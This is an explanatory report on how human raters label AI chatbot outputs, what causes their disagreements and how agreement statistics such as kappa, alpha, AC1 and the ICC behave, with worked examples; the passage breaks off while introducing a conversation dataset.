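# Reviewer consistency and inter-rater agreement in human labelling of AI outputs

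## How people label AI outputs and why their agreement is measured

Companies that build AI models pay people, called raters, to judge what the models produce. A rater might read a chatbot's reply, compare two edited photographs or check a generated spreadsheet. The rater then records a judgement in a fixed form, called a label, such as "acceptable", "four out of five" or "the first is better". An item is whatever the label applies to, such as one reply or a pair of replies. A rubric is the written instructions that define each label or score. Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which different raters give the same label to the same item.

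The work employs many people. OpenAI's projects have in some cases involved more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited by Cox (2026) in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Constantin (2026) reported in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that Anthropic and Google also have people review some of their users' chats. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public dataset of human preferences that Nvidia collected from more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions.

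### From reply to label

Project Lily is OpenAI's internal name for a labelling operation in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations and judge the chatbot's replies. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, describes the process using instruction guides, Slack channels and the rating system itself. A filter model first tries to remove personal information from a user's conversation, which is then added to the available tasks. Contractors choose tasks from a dashboard, so they have some say in who labels what. The screen shows the user's prompt, sometimes below a summary of what that person has used ChatGPT for before. The contractor reads the prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, and then rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT replies.

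Two raters may score a reply differently because one read the prompt as a request for advice and the other as a request for sympathy. Comparing their written summaries would reveal this difference.

One of the guides asks for replies that offer "helpful and accurate assistance" in a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". Some of the detailed rules are more concrete. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026) reports that contractors check for emojis, condescension and sycophancy, and that the chatbot may not claim human experience with a phrase such as "as a chef". Reviewers can see whether a reply contains an emoji, but two careful people could easily disagree about how warm a reply should be to someone asking about a dead parent's tax return.

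More than one person may assess the same output. Cox found that some contractors at OpenAI review other contractors' work. At Nvidia, Wang and colleagues took replies to each prompt from two different models and had three to five raters compare them independently. Raters could choose one of six scores, from −3 (the first reply is much better) to 3 (the second is much better) with no zero, or reject both replies as invalid. If any rater rejected both, the researchers removed the item from the dataset. Otherwise they kept the three scores closest to one another, averaged them and rounded the result.

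If four raters give −2, −1, −1 and 2, the 2 is dropped, the other three scores average −1.33, and the final label is −1, meaning the first reply is slightly better. If two raters give −2 and two give 2, even the closest three scores span four points. That exceeds the limit of two, so the item is discarded.

An organisation can average numerical ratings. For categories, it can take a majority vote or send disputed items to adjudication, in which the raters discuss the case or a further rater decides. Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Who Annotates in NLP?*, used both forms of adjudication, though on research papers rather than AI outputs. Two people labelled each task independently and discussed their differences, and a third settled any that remained. Voting takes less skilled time than adjudication, but it discards the minority label without anyone asking why the minority chose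 it. Adjudication may reveal that the minority had noticed a real fault. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, point out that both methods assume each item has a single true label, which the disagreement has obscured.

### Categories, scores and preferences

The simplest label is a category. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a test for medical chatbots, two physicians per case marked whether a model's reply met each criterion on a list. A score records degree, as in HelpSteer2, an earlier Nvidia dataset whose raters gave each reply one to five points for overall helpfulness. A preference records which of two replies is better, and sometimes by how much.

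Preference labelling needs the least written guidance, and some organisations supply very little. *Humans Are Reading Copilot Prompts — And They're Horrified* (Cox, 2026) quotes instructions to contractors who compare pairs of AI-edited images for Microsoft: "When in doubt go with your first impression." The instruction is reasonable if Microsoft wants to know which picture people will like at a glance, but it gives a supervisor almost no grounds for calling a dissenting rater wrong.

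Scores for two replies can be converted into a preference by subtracting one from the other. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, treated a gap of one point between two HelpSteer2 scores as a slight preference and a gap of two or more as a significant one. A preference can't be converted back into scores, because the preferred reply may still be bad. The form of the label also affects how often raters agree. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of research on rater disagreement, report that fine-grained ratings vary more from person to person than two-way labels do, and that scores and preferences capture related but distinct judgements.

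### What the labels are for

Developers use labels to train models, to evaluate them, and to check automated judges.

In training, preferences usually feed a reward model, a second model that learns to predict which reply people would choose. It assigns each reply a number, r, and the common Bradley–Terry method turns the difference between two such numbers into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

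Two replies with equal rewards each have a 50% chance of being preferred, while a lead of two points gives reply A a chance of about 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the raters' choices, and developers then train the chatbot towards replies that earn high rewards. If developers use only the majority choice as the label, a three-to-two split looks the same as a unanimous verdict. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one reply about as strongly on items that had divided the raters as on items where the raters agreed. Training on every individual label instead of the majority did not fix this.

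Evaluations use labels to produce published results. For *GDPval*, a benchmark of professional work, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) asked people in each occupation to rank pieces of work by models and human professionals, without labels showing which was which. The researchers sampled each model three times per task and had three people grade each sample. Over 220 tasks, that makes 1,980 comparisons per model, each taking more than an hour on average.

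Costs like these explain the appeal of an LLM judge, a language model that labels or scores the outputs of other models. Before trusting one, an organisation compares its labels with human labels. The automated grader for GDPval agreed with the experts 66% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Without measuring agreement between the experts, a developer could not tell whether 66% was a failure of the grader or close to the best that the task allows.

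### Agreement in place of an answer key

Programs can check arithmetic, so people label the outputs that a program cannot easily verify; Wang and colleagues give the example of an engaging story. An organisation can settle the answers to some items in advance and use them to test its raters, but for most items the human label is the closest available thing to a correct answer. The organisation can still measure reliability, which is whether a different rater, or the same rater on another day, would give the same label. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) compared raters with one another and also repeated five questions to measure how often raters matched their own earlier answers, which is called intra-rater agreement.

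Low agreement is a problem for all three uses because it means that the label depends heavily on which contractor did the task. Managers can break agreement figures down by item, rater or rule to find ambiguous prompts, raters who often differ from the others, and instructions that people interpret differently. Raters sometimes agree by chance, and statistics such as kappa and alpha correct for that. Yet researchers often leave agreement out of their papers. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract 2,667 labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published at computational linguistics venues between 2018 and 2025. Agreement values and adjudication were among the details most often missing, especially in studies that evaluated models.

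High agreement between raters does not guarantee that their labels are valid, meaning that they capture what the organisation wants to know. For example, two raters checking medical replies for accuracy might have no time to look anything up, and so pass every reply that cites a journal. They would agree almost perfectly, but their labels would measure whether replies contain citations rather than whether they are accurate.

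Something similar has happened in practice with television programmes. Kraus and Kroll retell how researchers at UCLA sorted shows into categories of violence and, after much effort, got their raters to agree. But the resulting scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would accept.

The rate at which two reviewers agree can show the minimum share of labels that are wrong, but not the actual share. The two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* gave the same verdict on 75.6% of 911 items. If each item has one right answer, then every disagreement contains exactly one wrong label, so at least 12.2% of all the labels are wrong. The true share could be much higher, because both physicians may have made the same mistake on any number of the items where they agreed.

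Two groups of raters can each be reliable and still measure different things. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared a single LLM judge's scores for 1,600 summaries with scores from three experts and five crowdworkers. The judge's scores correlated between 0.43 and 0.61 with the experts' scores, but only between 0.03 and 0.07 with the crowdworkers'. Each group's combined scores were reliable, so a developer could not have used reliability to decide which group to follow.

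Project Lily also raises a question of validity. Its guide asks for accurate assistance, but Tech Times UK reports that the project does not grade accuracy beyond obvious mistakes. Strong agreement among its contractors would therefore be evidence about the replies' tone and helpfulness, but hardly any evidence that they are true. Checking their truth would require a different test and probably different raters. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that reliability is much easier to measure than validity, and that researchers can often do no more for validity than argue that their judges and rules should produce it.

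### Where disagreement comes from

When two raters give different labels, one may have made a mistake, the rubric or the item may be unclear, or the raters may disagree about what a good reply is.

Rater error includes misreading, inattention, guessing and shirking. Some OpenAI contractors have lost work for using an AI to do the job. Showing raters the same item twice exposes some of these errors. Xu and Jurgens cite a study by Abercrombie and colleagues in which raters contradicted themselves about a quarter of the time across four language-labelling tasks. Some of those contradictions may not be due to carelessness, since a person who finds two options nearly equal may honestly choose differently on a second reading.

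Unclear instructions make careful people disagree. One Project Lily contractor complained that the rules constantly shift and frequently clash, according to Tech Times UK's summary of the 404 Media report. The item being labelled can also cause disagreement. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One model replied with a speech about how robust and scalable it was, while another displayed a database prompt and waited for a command. Both are fair readings of the request. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) provides further evidence that texts and instructions cause disagreement, although it covers text-coding studies and not the rating of AI replies. Language models disagreed with a human rater mostly on texts that two other human raters had already disagreed about. Random carelessness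 among the human raters would not produce that pattern.

Raters who understand the task can still have different preferences. When two models were asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, one wrote 356 words and the other wrote 53, and raters split over which reply they preferred. Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements from two preference datasets by cause, allowing several causes per item. Verbosity contributed to 38% of the disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other. Errors in the replies, which raters can miss or weigh differently, contributed to 14% and 24%. The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste and not rater error. This is plausible for open-ended chat, but the percentages are rough because the researchers assigned the causes themselves and agreed with one another only moderately. About a fifth of the cases also involved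 underspecified prompts, which are a fault of the item more than a matter of taste.

The remedy for a disagreement depends on its cause. Extra raters can outvote a careless one, but they can't fix contradictory rules, which someone has to rewrite. Where people want different things from a chatbot, neither step helps, and the organisation must decide whose preference counts or keep the full range of labels. Kraus and Kroll suggest judging the cause by the task: disagreement over how often a name appears in a document is almost certainly error, while disagreement over whether language is sexist may well reflect the raters' convictions. They also advise running a small pilot and reading through the disagreements before the main work begins, because conflicting labels alone don't show why raters disagreed. For example, a contractor who faithfully applies last week's version of a rule looks the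 same in the data as one who wasn't paying attention.

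## Measuring agreement: percentages, kappa and alpha

Suppose two raters each mark the same 100 chatbot replies as safe or unsafe. Four counts are enough to measure how well they agree: the replies both called unsafe, the replies both called safe, the replies only the first rater called unsafe, and the replies only the second rater called unsafe. Raw agreement is the share of replies that both raters labelled the same way. If they match on 90 replies, raw agreement is 0.90, or 90%.

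The percentage is easy to understand, but it can flatter. Two people who tossed coins would match on about half the replies, and two who clicked "safe" every time without reading would match on all of them. Kappa, alpha and similar coefficients subtract the agreement that chance would produce, and most have the same form:

coefficient = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected from chance. The numerator is the amount by which observed agreement exceeds chance agreement, and the denominator is the largest that amount could be. A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level expected from chance, and a negative value means agreement below that level.

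Researchers can count observed agreement (p_o) directly from the labels, but they have to estimate chance agreement (p_e), because a guessed label looks the same as a considered one. Each coefficient bases this estimate on an assumption about how raters guess, and most arguments over agreement statistics are about that assumption.

### Models of chance

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, is for two raters. For each label k, multiply the share of items to which rater A gave it (a_k) by the share to which rater B gave it (b_k), then add up the results:

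p_e = Σ a_k × b_k

If A calls 20% of replies unsafe and B calls 10% unsafe, by chance they would both say "unsafe" on 2% of replies and both say "safe" on 72%, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.74. *Beyond kappa*, a review of the field by Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), explains that this calculation assumes A and B guess independently, each at their own usual rate.

Scott's pi, from 1955, pools the raters. It takes the average share for each label, m_k, and squares it:

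p_e = Σ m_k²

Fleiss' kappa, despite its name, extends Scott's pi to any number of raters. If N people label an item and n_k of them choose label k, the raw agreement on that item is the share of pairs who match:

Σ n_k(n_k − 1) / (N(N − 1))

If five raters split four to one on an item, six of their ten pairs agree, so the item scores 0.6. The average score over all items is p_o. Because the formula pools everyone's labels, different people can rate different items, which suits crowdsourced work.

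Free-marginal kappa, in the form Justus Randolph proposed in 2005, sets p_e = 1/q for q labels, regardless of how often the raters used each one. The version for two raters is much older. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement measures, attributes it to a 1954 paper by Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein. When there are only two labels, some researchers call the same quantity PABAK.

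AC1 rests on a more elaborate argument by the statistician Kilem Gwet. Chance agreement can occur only where at least one rater guesses, and raters do not guess on every item. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that a guess between two labels produces a match half the time. The paper then estimates how often raters guess from how evenly they spread their labels, taking an even split as a sign of much guessing and a lopsided split as a sign of little. If m is the average share of items called unsafe, this gives

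p_e = ½ × 4m(1 − m) = 2m(1 − m)

With q labels, the formula becomes p_e = Σ m_k(1 − m_k) / (q − 1).

### More raters, missing labels and ordered scores

Large labelling projects rarely have two people who label everything. Krippendorff's alpha, which began in content analysis, the systematic coding of texts and broadcasts, copes with most of the complications. It compares observed disagreement, D_o, with the disagreement expected from chance, D_e:

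α = 1 − D_o / D_e

For two raters and two labels, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, reduces this to

α = 1 − (n − 1) × d / (n_0 × n_1)

where n is the total number of labels, d is the number of disputed items, and n_0 and n_1 are the number of times the raters used each label. In Krippendorff's example, Meg and Owen judge ten items and match on six. Between them they use one label 14 times and the other 6 times, so alpha is 1 − (19 × 4)/(14 × 6), or 0.095. Their 60% agreement is barely better than chance.

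Alpha's chance model pools all the raters' labels and draws pairs without replacement, so alpha is Scott's pi with a small correction for sample size. When two raters label everything, alpha approximately equals Cohen's kappa, but only if both raters use the labels at the same rates. James writes that the two are equal whenever two raters label everything, as does *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026), a study of 21 LLM judges.

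Alpha uses all the labels an item has and drops the item only if just one person labelled it. Another of Krippendorff's examples has four raters and twelve items, with seven of the 48 labels missing. Alpha is 0.743 if the labels 1 to 5 are treated as unordered names, 0.815 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as evenly spaced numbers. The unordered version treats a disagreement between 1 and 4 the same as one between 1 and 2, while the numerical version weights each disagreement by the squared difference between the labels. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed alpha as the standard measure because it works with any number of raters, any type of scale and incomplete data.

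Weighted kappa adapts Cohen's kappa to ordered scores. It applies a penalty w to each kind of disagreement:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w × observed share) / (Σ w × expected share)

A linear penalty is the distance between the two scores, and a quadratic penalty is the square of that distance. On a five-point scale, linear weights penalise a 1 against a 5 four times as heavily as a 1 against a 2, and quadratic weights penalise it sixteen times as heavily. Both schemes penalise a gap of a given size equally wherever it falls on the scale. If a reply passes at 4 and fails at 3, the gap between those scores matters more than the gap between 1 and 2, and the analyst would need custom weights to reflect that.

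With more than two raters, analysts can average Cohen's weighted kappa over every pair. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* reports both this average and Fleiss' kappa for its five raters. On one criterion, individual raters marked between 1 and 13 of the 30 outputs below target. Such gaps affect the two coefficients differently because they lower the chance agreement term in Cohen's kappa but not in Fleiss' kappa, which calculates it from the raters' pooled ratings.

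For numerical scores, the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) estimates how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between items. When different people rate each item, the usual version is

ICC(1,1) = (B − W) / (B + (k − 1)W)

where k is the number of scores per item, W is the average variance among the scores for a single item, and B is k times the variance of the items' mean scores. A related version, ICC(1,k) = (B − W)/B, gives the reliability of the average of k scores.

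Other versions differ in whether they count one rater being stricter than another as disagreement. Suppose one person scores three replies 2, 3 and 4, and a colleague scores each one point lower, at 1, 2 and 3. The consistency version gives 1, because both people order and space the replies identically. The absolute agreement version gives 0.67. An ordinary correlation would also be 1, so a high correlation between two raters is poor evidence that their scores are interchangeable.

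| Measure | Model of chance | More than two raters | Missing labels | Ordered scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | None | Average over pairs | Drops items with one label | No |
| Cohen's kappa | Each rater's own label rates | Average over pairs | Drops items with one label | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | Pooled label rates | Yes | No, needs equal numbers per item | No |
| Free-marginal kappa | All labels equally likely | Yes | Not in its usual form | No |
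| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled rates, without replacement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gwet's AC1 | Guessing estimated from spread of labels | Yes | Yes | Yes, as AC2 |
| Weighted kappa | Each rater's own label rates | Average over pairs | Drops items with one label | Yes |
| Intraclass correlation | None, compares variances | Yes | In some versions | Yes, as numbers |

Fleiss, Nee and Landis (1979), in *Large sample variance of kappa in the case of different sets of raters*, showed that when the set of raters changes from item to item, kappa equals the one-way ICC, apart from terms that vanish as the number of items grows. Kappa, like the ICC, therefore depends on how much the items differ. It can be low because the raters make many mistakes, or because nearly all the items deserve the same label.

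### Two batches with 90% agreement

Raw agreement can be the same for two batches of 100 replies with very different mixes of labels. In a balanced batch, two raters might both say "unsafe" on 45 replies and both say "safe" on 45. In a mostly safe batch, they might both say "unsafe" on 2 and both say "safe" on 88. In each batch they disagree on the other 10 replies, with each rater saying "unsafe" on 5 of them, so raw agreement is 90% in both.

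| Coefficient | Balanced: p_e | Balanced: result | Mostly safe: p_e | Mostly safe: result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.24 |
| Free-marginal kappa | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.89 |

In the mostly safe batch, each rater calls 7% of replies unsafe. Cohen's formula gives a chance agreement of 0.07² + 0.93², or about 0.87, which leaves room for 13 percentage points of improvement over chance. The raters achieved 3 of them. Gwet's formula gives a chance agreement of 2 × 0.07 × 0.93, or about 0.13, which leaves room for 87 points, of which the raters achieved 77. The two chance terms always add up to 1 when two raters use two labels at the same rates as each other. Cohen's model implies that agreement is nearly automatic in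 a lopsided batch, while Gwet's implies that raters are hardly ever guessing.

Agreement can also be calculated separately for each label. In the balanced batch, when one rater says "unsafe", the other agrees 45 times out of 50. In the mostly safe batch, the other agrees 2 times out of 7 for "unsafe" and 88 times out of 93 for "safe". The raters in that batch agree very well about which replies are safe and badly about which are unsafe, but the overall percentage mostly reflects the safe replies because they are so common. This matters little to a manager who wants to know roughly what share of replies is safe. It is a serious problem for one who plans to train a filter on the unsafe labels, and it is visible in kappa but not in AC1.

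### The dispute over rare labels

Statisticians call it a paradox when high raw agreement comes with a low kappa. In Gwet's example, two raters label 125 cases. Both say "plus" on 118, and they disagree on the other 7. Raw agreement is 94.4%, Scott's pi is −0.03, and AC1 is 0.94. Gwet considers such raters clearly reliable. But if "minus" means unsafe, the raters flagged seven replies between them and never flagged the same one, so a coefficient near zero seems a fair measure of their ability to find the same unsafe replies.

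Gwet has a better argument, which is that a measure of reliability should not fall sharply when the raters are just as accurate as before. If two people each label 95% of safe replies and 95% of unsafe replies correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 90.5% of items whatever the proportion of unsafe replies. Yet their kappa is 0.81 if half the replies are unsafe, 0.45 if 5% are, and 0.14 if 1% are.

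The labels have become less trustworthy, although the raters are as reliable as before. With 1% of replies unsafe, each of these raters would flag 5.9% of the batch, and about five in six flags would be false alarms. Kappa is low because most "unsafe" labels are now wrong. This makes kappa a bad way to compare the skill of two teams who worked on different material, but a reasonable way to judge whether a particular set of labels is fit to use.

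AC1 can underestimate guessing. If a bored rater clicks "safe" on everything, the labels become lopsided, and the formula then puts that rater's share of guesses close to zero. Free-marginal kappa doesn't estimate chance agreement from the labels, so it allows comparisons between batches with different mixes of labels. With two labels, though, it is twice the raw agreement minus one, so it offers no protection against two raters who share a habit of clicking "safe". It also rises if someone adds options that nobody uses. At 90% agreement, it is 0.80 with two options and 0.87 with four.

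Besides being sensitive to rare labels, Cohen's kappa can rise slightly when raters differ systematically. If all ten disagreements in the mostly safe batch went the same way, with one rater saying "unsafe" 12 times and the other twice, kappa would rise from 0.23 to 0.26. Kappa is also uninformative when one rater gives every item the same label. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) had two people check samples from each stage of an automated pipeline, and in some subsets one of them chose the common label every time. Raw agreement and p_e then both equal the share of items to which the other person gave that label. The numerator is therefore zero, and kappa is 0.000 even where the two people agreed on nearly every item.

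Weighted kappa can also be low when raters mostly agree. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), which tests a system for extracting legal reasoning from court judgments, two raters gave identical scores for the form of a summary 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than a point, yet their weighted kappa was −0.11. A sample of just 14 summaries could produce these figures if one rater marked down one summary and the other marked down two others. Three low scores are too few to conclude much about the raters. The paper gives AC2 instead. On another measure, where the raters' counts were well spread, weighted kappa was 0.85 to 0.91.

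Not every low kappa should be explained away like this. *Measurement in Health and Disease*, a university teaching page, describes 94 schoolchildren in Derbyshire who answered a question about smoking twice, on paper and in an interview. Their two answers matched 91.5% of the time, for a kappa of 0.80. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts reviewed a language model's annotations of 25 traces, the step-by-step records of AI agents' work. The experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, slightly more often than the children's answers did, but their kappa was 0.067.

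The paper attributes the low value to how common the label "correct" was, and adds PABAK as a correction. But the experts agreed with the model's annotations 95.7% of the time. If that means they endorsed 95.7% of the annotations, experts who objected at random at the same rate would have agreed with one another about 91.8% of the time. The real experts' agreement was less than one percentage point higher. They hardly ever objected to the same annotation, and PABAK doesn't show this because it only rescales the percentage agreement.

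Two studies that did not have humans rate AI replies support using kappa for the same reason. In *Measuring the State of Open Science in Transportation Using Large Language Models* (2026), two people and a language model coded research papers, and the paper warns that raters can reach a high percentage agreement just because they all answer "no" most of the time. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025), three language models labelled medical answers. All three labelled nearly every answer "false" in one category, so their percentage agreement was high, but their kappas were low because they disagreed about which few answers were true.

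Other researchers report both kinds of figure. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports raw agreement alongside alpha and kappa because almost every label for refusal can be "no" in safety tests. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) paid 46 contractors to grade documents that AI systems had ranked for a search query. They judged a document complete in only 11.8% of cases. On that question kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, which together imply raw agreement of about 88%. A reader who saw only one of these figures could think the contractors' agreement was mediocre or excellent, depending on which figure it was.

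### Persian idioms

*FFE-HALLU* (Hosseini, Yousefzadeh and Yaghoobzadeh, 2026), a benchmark of Persian idioms and proverbs, is a real example with AI outputs, and it also gives reason not to take published coefficients on trust. Six language models had to supply a Persian expression that matched a given meaning and, in another task, a Persian equivalent of an English idiom. Two native speakers labelled each output as correct, incorrect (a real expression with the wrong meaning) or hallucinated (no such expression exists). One model, asked for an idiom about someone who feels superior to others, offered "a mouse in a haystack", which is not a Persian saying.

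| Model | Expression from meaning: hallucinated | Raw agreement | Kappa | Translation: hallucinated | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20.5% | 91.5% | 0.84 | 25% | 90.2% | 0.80 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 86.5% | 0.82 | 31% | 91.2% | 0.84 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 27% | 88.0% | 0.78 | 56% | 92.2% | 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42% | 83.5% | 0.72 | 62% | 88.1% | 0.77 |
| Gemma3-27B | 39.5% | 87.5% | 0.66 | 76% | 89.1% | 0.70 |
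| Qwen3-235B | 69.5% | 94.0% | 0.58 | 94% | 95.9% | 0.58 |

(The hallucination rates for the first task are for meanings that people wrote; the models also received paraphrases, with similar results for Qwen.)

Qwen's outputs have the highest raw agreement and the lowest kappa in both tasks. Hosseini and colleagues attribute the high raw agreement to blatant fabrications, which are easy to spot, and say that stronger models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude produce more borderline cases. They suggest that, in general, models that hallucinate more get higher agreement.

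The table doesn't show that raters generally agree more about models that hallucinate more. On the first task, DeepSeek-V3 hallucinated more than any model except Qwen, yet raters agreed least about its outputs. In translation, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemma hallucinated on most items, but raters agreed less about their outputs than about those of GPT-4.1 and Claude. Only Qwen fits the pattern. Measured by kappa, raters seem to do almost the opposite and agree best about the stronger models, but kappa is no better a test of how easy the outputs are to judge, because it falls when one label dominates.

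In translation, the dominance of one label explains Qwen's row well. If 94% of outputs are hallucinations, chance agreement is about 0.89, and 95.9% raw agreement should give a kappa of about 0.64, close to the published 0.58. The percentages fit a sample of 193 outputs, which would mean eight disagreements. That is a lot, because only about a dozen of Qwen's translations were real Persian expressions. Raters may well have found the fabrications easy to label, but they had trouble with the few remaining outputs.

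The same explanation fails on the first task. Qwen hallucinated 69.5% of the time, gave a wrong but real expression 23.5% of the time and was correct 7% of the time, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.54 and a kappa of about 0.87. These shares come from the final labels, after a third person had settled disputes, but the raters disagreed on only 6% of outputs, too few to bring kappa near 0.58. The paper gives Claude a kappa of 0.82, but with three labels and 86.5% agreement, kappa cannot exceed 0.80. Gemma's 0.66 also looks too low. The translation kappas fit the label shares for all six models, so the error is probably in the first task's figures, not in the method. Qwen's translations are a better example of the rare-label effect.

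Hosseini and colleagues also compared human labels with those of LLM judges. For Qwen's translations, GPT-4.1 as a judge agreed with people 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.06. This kappa is low because agreement was poor, as GPT-4.1 often mistook invented expressions for real ones, a problem the paper notes elsewhere. The paper attributes such results to people and judges both consistently choosing "hallucinated", but that can't be the explanation here, because a judge that always chose "hallucinated" would have matched the human labels 94% of the time.

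### Where the thresholds come from

Many papers describe a kappa of 0.65 as "substantial". The label comes from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which calls values below 0 poor, 0 to 0.20 slight, 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and 0.81 to 1 almost perfect. Landis and Koch offered no evidence for these boundaries, which they called "clearly arbitrary". They described them as useful benchmarks for discussing one example, in which two neurologists sorted patients by how likely they were to have multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43% of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 48% of 69 from New Orleans, giving kappas of about 0.21 and 0.30.

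The kappa bands are repeated more widely than the caveat that they are arbitrary. For instance, the CBU statistics Wiki's *Benchmarks for kappa* (2013) lists them for researchers without the word "arbitrary" and slightly alters them by defining "poor" as exactly zero.

Krippendorff's cut-offs are stricter. He advises researchers to rely on labels with an alpha of at least 0.800 and to draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800. In his textbook *Content Analysis*, first published in 1980, he presented these figures as the policy of a 1969 study of television violence on which he had worked, and suggested that they might serve as a guideline elsewhere. Later editions advise researchers to set the standard according to how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* cites 0.60 as an industry standard for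 kappa and adds in a footnote that many texts recommend 0.80.

No fixed threshold, even a more carefully derived one, could work for every project, because an agreement score also depends on the choice of coefficient and the mix of labels. The mostly safe batch is "fair" by Cohen's kappa and "almost perfect" by AC1. The imaginary raters who are right 95% of the time go from "almost perfect" to "slight" as unsafe replies become rarer.

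The use of the labels matters just as much. For a single contractor's grade, Schmidt and colleagues found an alpha of 0.571, well below Krippendorff's minimum. But their analysis used the average grade from at least three contractors. If one score has reliability r, the average of k scores has reliability

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.571 and k = 3 this gives 0.80, close to the researchers' estimate of 0.802, which is good by a common guideline for the ICC. The labels were too noisy to trust individually but reliable enough when averaged. A developer who compares two models over thousands of ratings can tolerate a great deal of random disagreement, far more than one who blocks individual replies based on one person's judgment. Averaging won't remove a mistake that all the raters share, however.

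### What to report

A report of agreement should first state how many raters there were, how many labelled each item, how many items they shared and how those items were chosen. It should give the agreement measured before any discussion, as *Move Fast and Mend Things* does, because raters who have settled their disputes will agree perfectly.

For two raters and a handful of labels, the full table of counts is small and lets readers calculate any coefficient they prefer. It would also have exposed the errors in the Persian figures. With more raters, the report should at least give how often each rater used each label. In the drug-discovery study, individual raters failed between 1 and 13 of the same 30 outputs, and that range shows the trouble with the criterion better than any coefficient could.

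The report should then give raw agreement and at least one chance-corrected coefficient, named precisely enough for someone else to reproduce it. "Kappa" alone could mean Cohen's, Fleiss' or the free-marginal form. The report should also state the type of scale used for alpha, the weights used for weighted kappa and the version of the ICC. If one label is rare, readers also need the agreement on that label alone, such as the 2 out of 7 in the mostly safe batch.

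Raw agreement and kappa must be calculated on the same items. Norman and colleagues sensibly recommend making the chance-corrected figure the headline, but their own example goes wrong on this point. On MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot replies with human preferences, raw agreement for their 21 LLM judges was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa. They attribute the gap to chance correction, saying that 85% agreement with a chance baseline of one third corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48, but the formula gives 0.78. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from ties, because the percentage leaves out every pair that people rated as equal, while kappa appears to include them. Researchers should report how they handled ties, skipped items and answers such as "can't tell".

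When the final label is an average or a majority vote, the report should give the reliability of that label as well as that of a single rater. It should also give a confidence interval, especially when few items were labelled by more than one rater. Schmidt and colleagues reported both and also recalculated alpha with each contractor left out in turn. It stayed between 0.554 and 0.581, so no one contractor was responsible for the disagreement. James adds that researchers should show examples of ambiguous items, which let readers judge whether the raters were careless or the question was hard.

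## How far raters of AI outputs agree

Published kappa values for agreement between raters of AI outputs range from about 0.3 to 0.996. Agreement seems to depend more on how much judgement the label leaves to the rater than on the subject. Measured by kappa, physicians grading medical replies agree about as well as contractors grading everyday conversation. Members of one group of professionals agree on nearly every verdict, while members of another pick the same piece of work only 71% of the time.

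### Everyday conversation

*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) presents UPHELD, a dataset for testing chatbots on ordinary dialogue. Professional writers hired through the freelancing marketplace Upwork composed conversations about tasks such as cancelling a subscription or planning a trip. At each point in a conversation, the researchers hid the writer's next turn and had language models write their own. Raters then saw the conversation so far, the writer's turn and the model's turn, without being told which was which.

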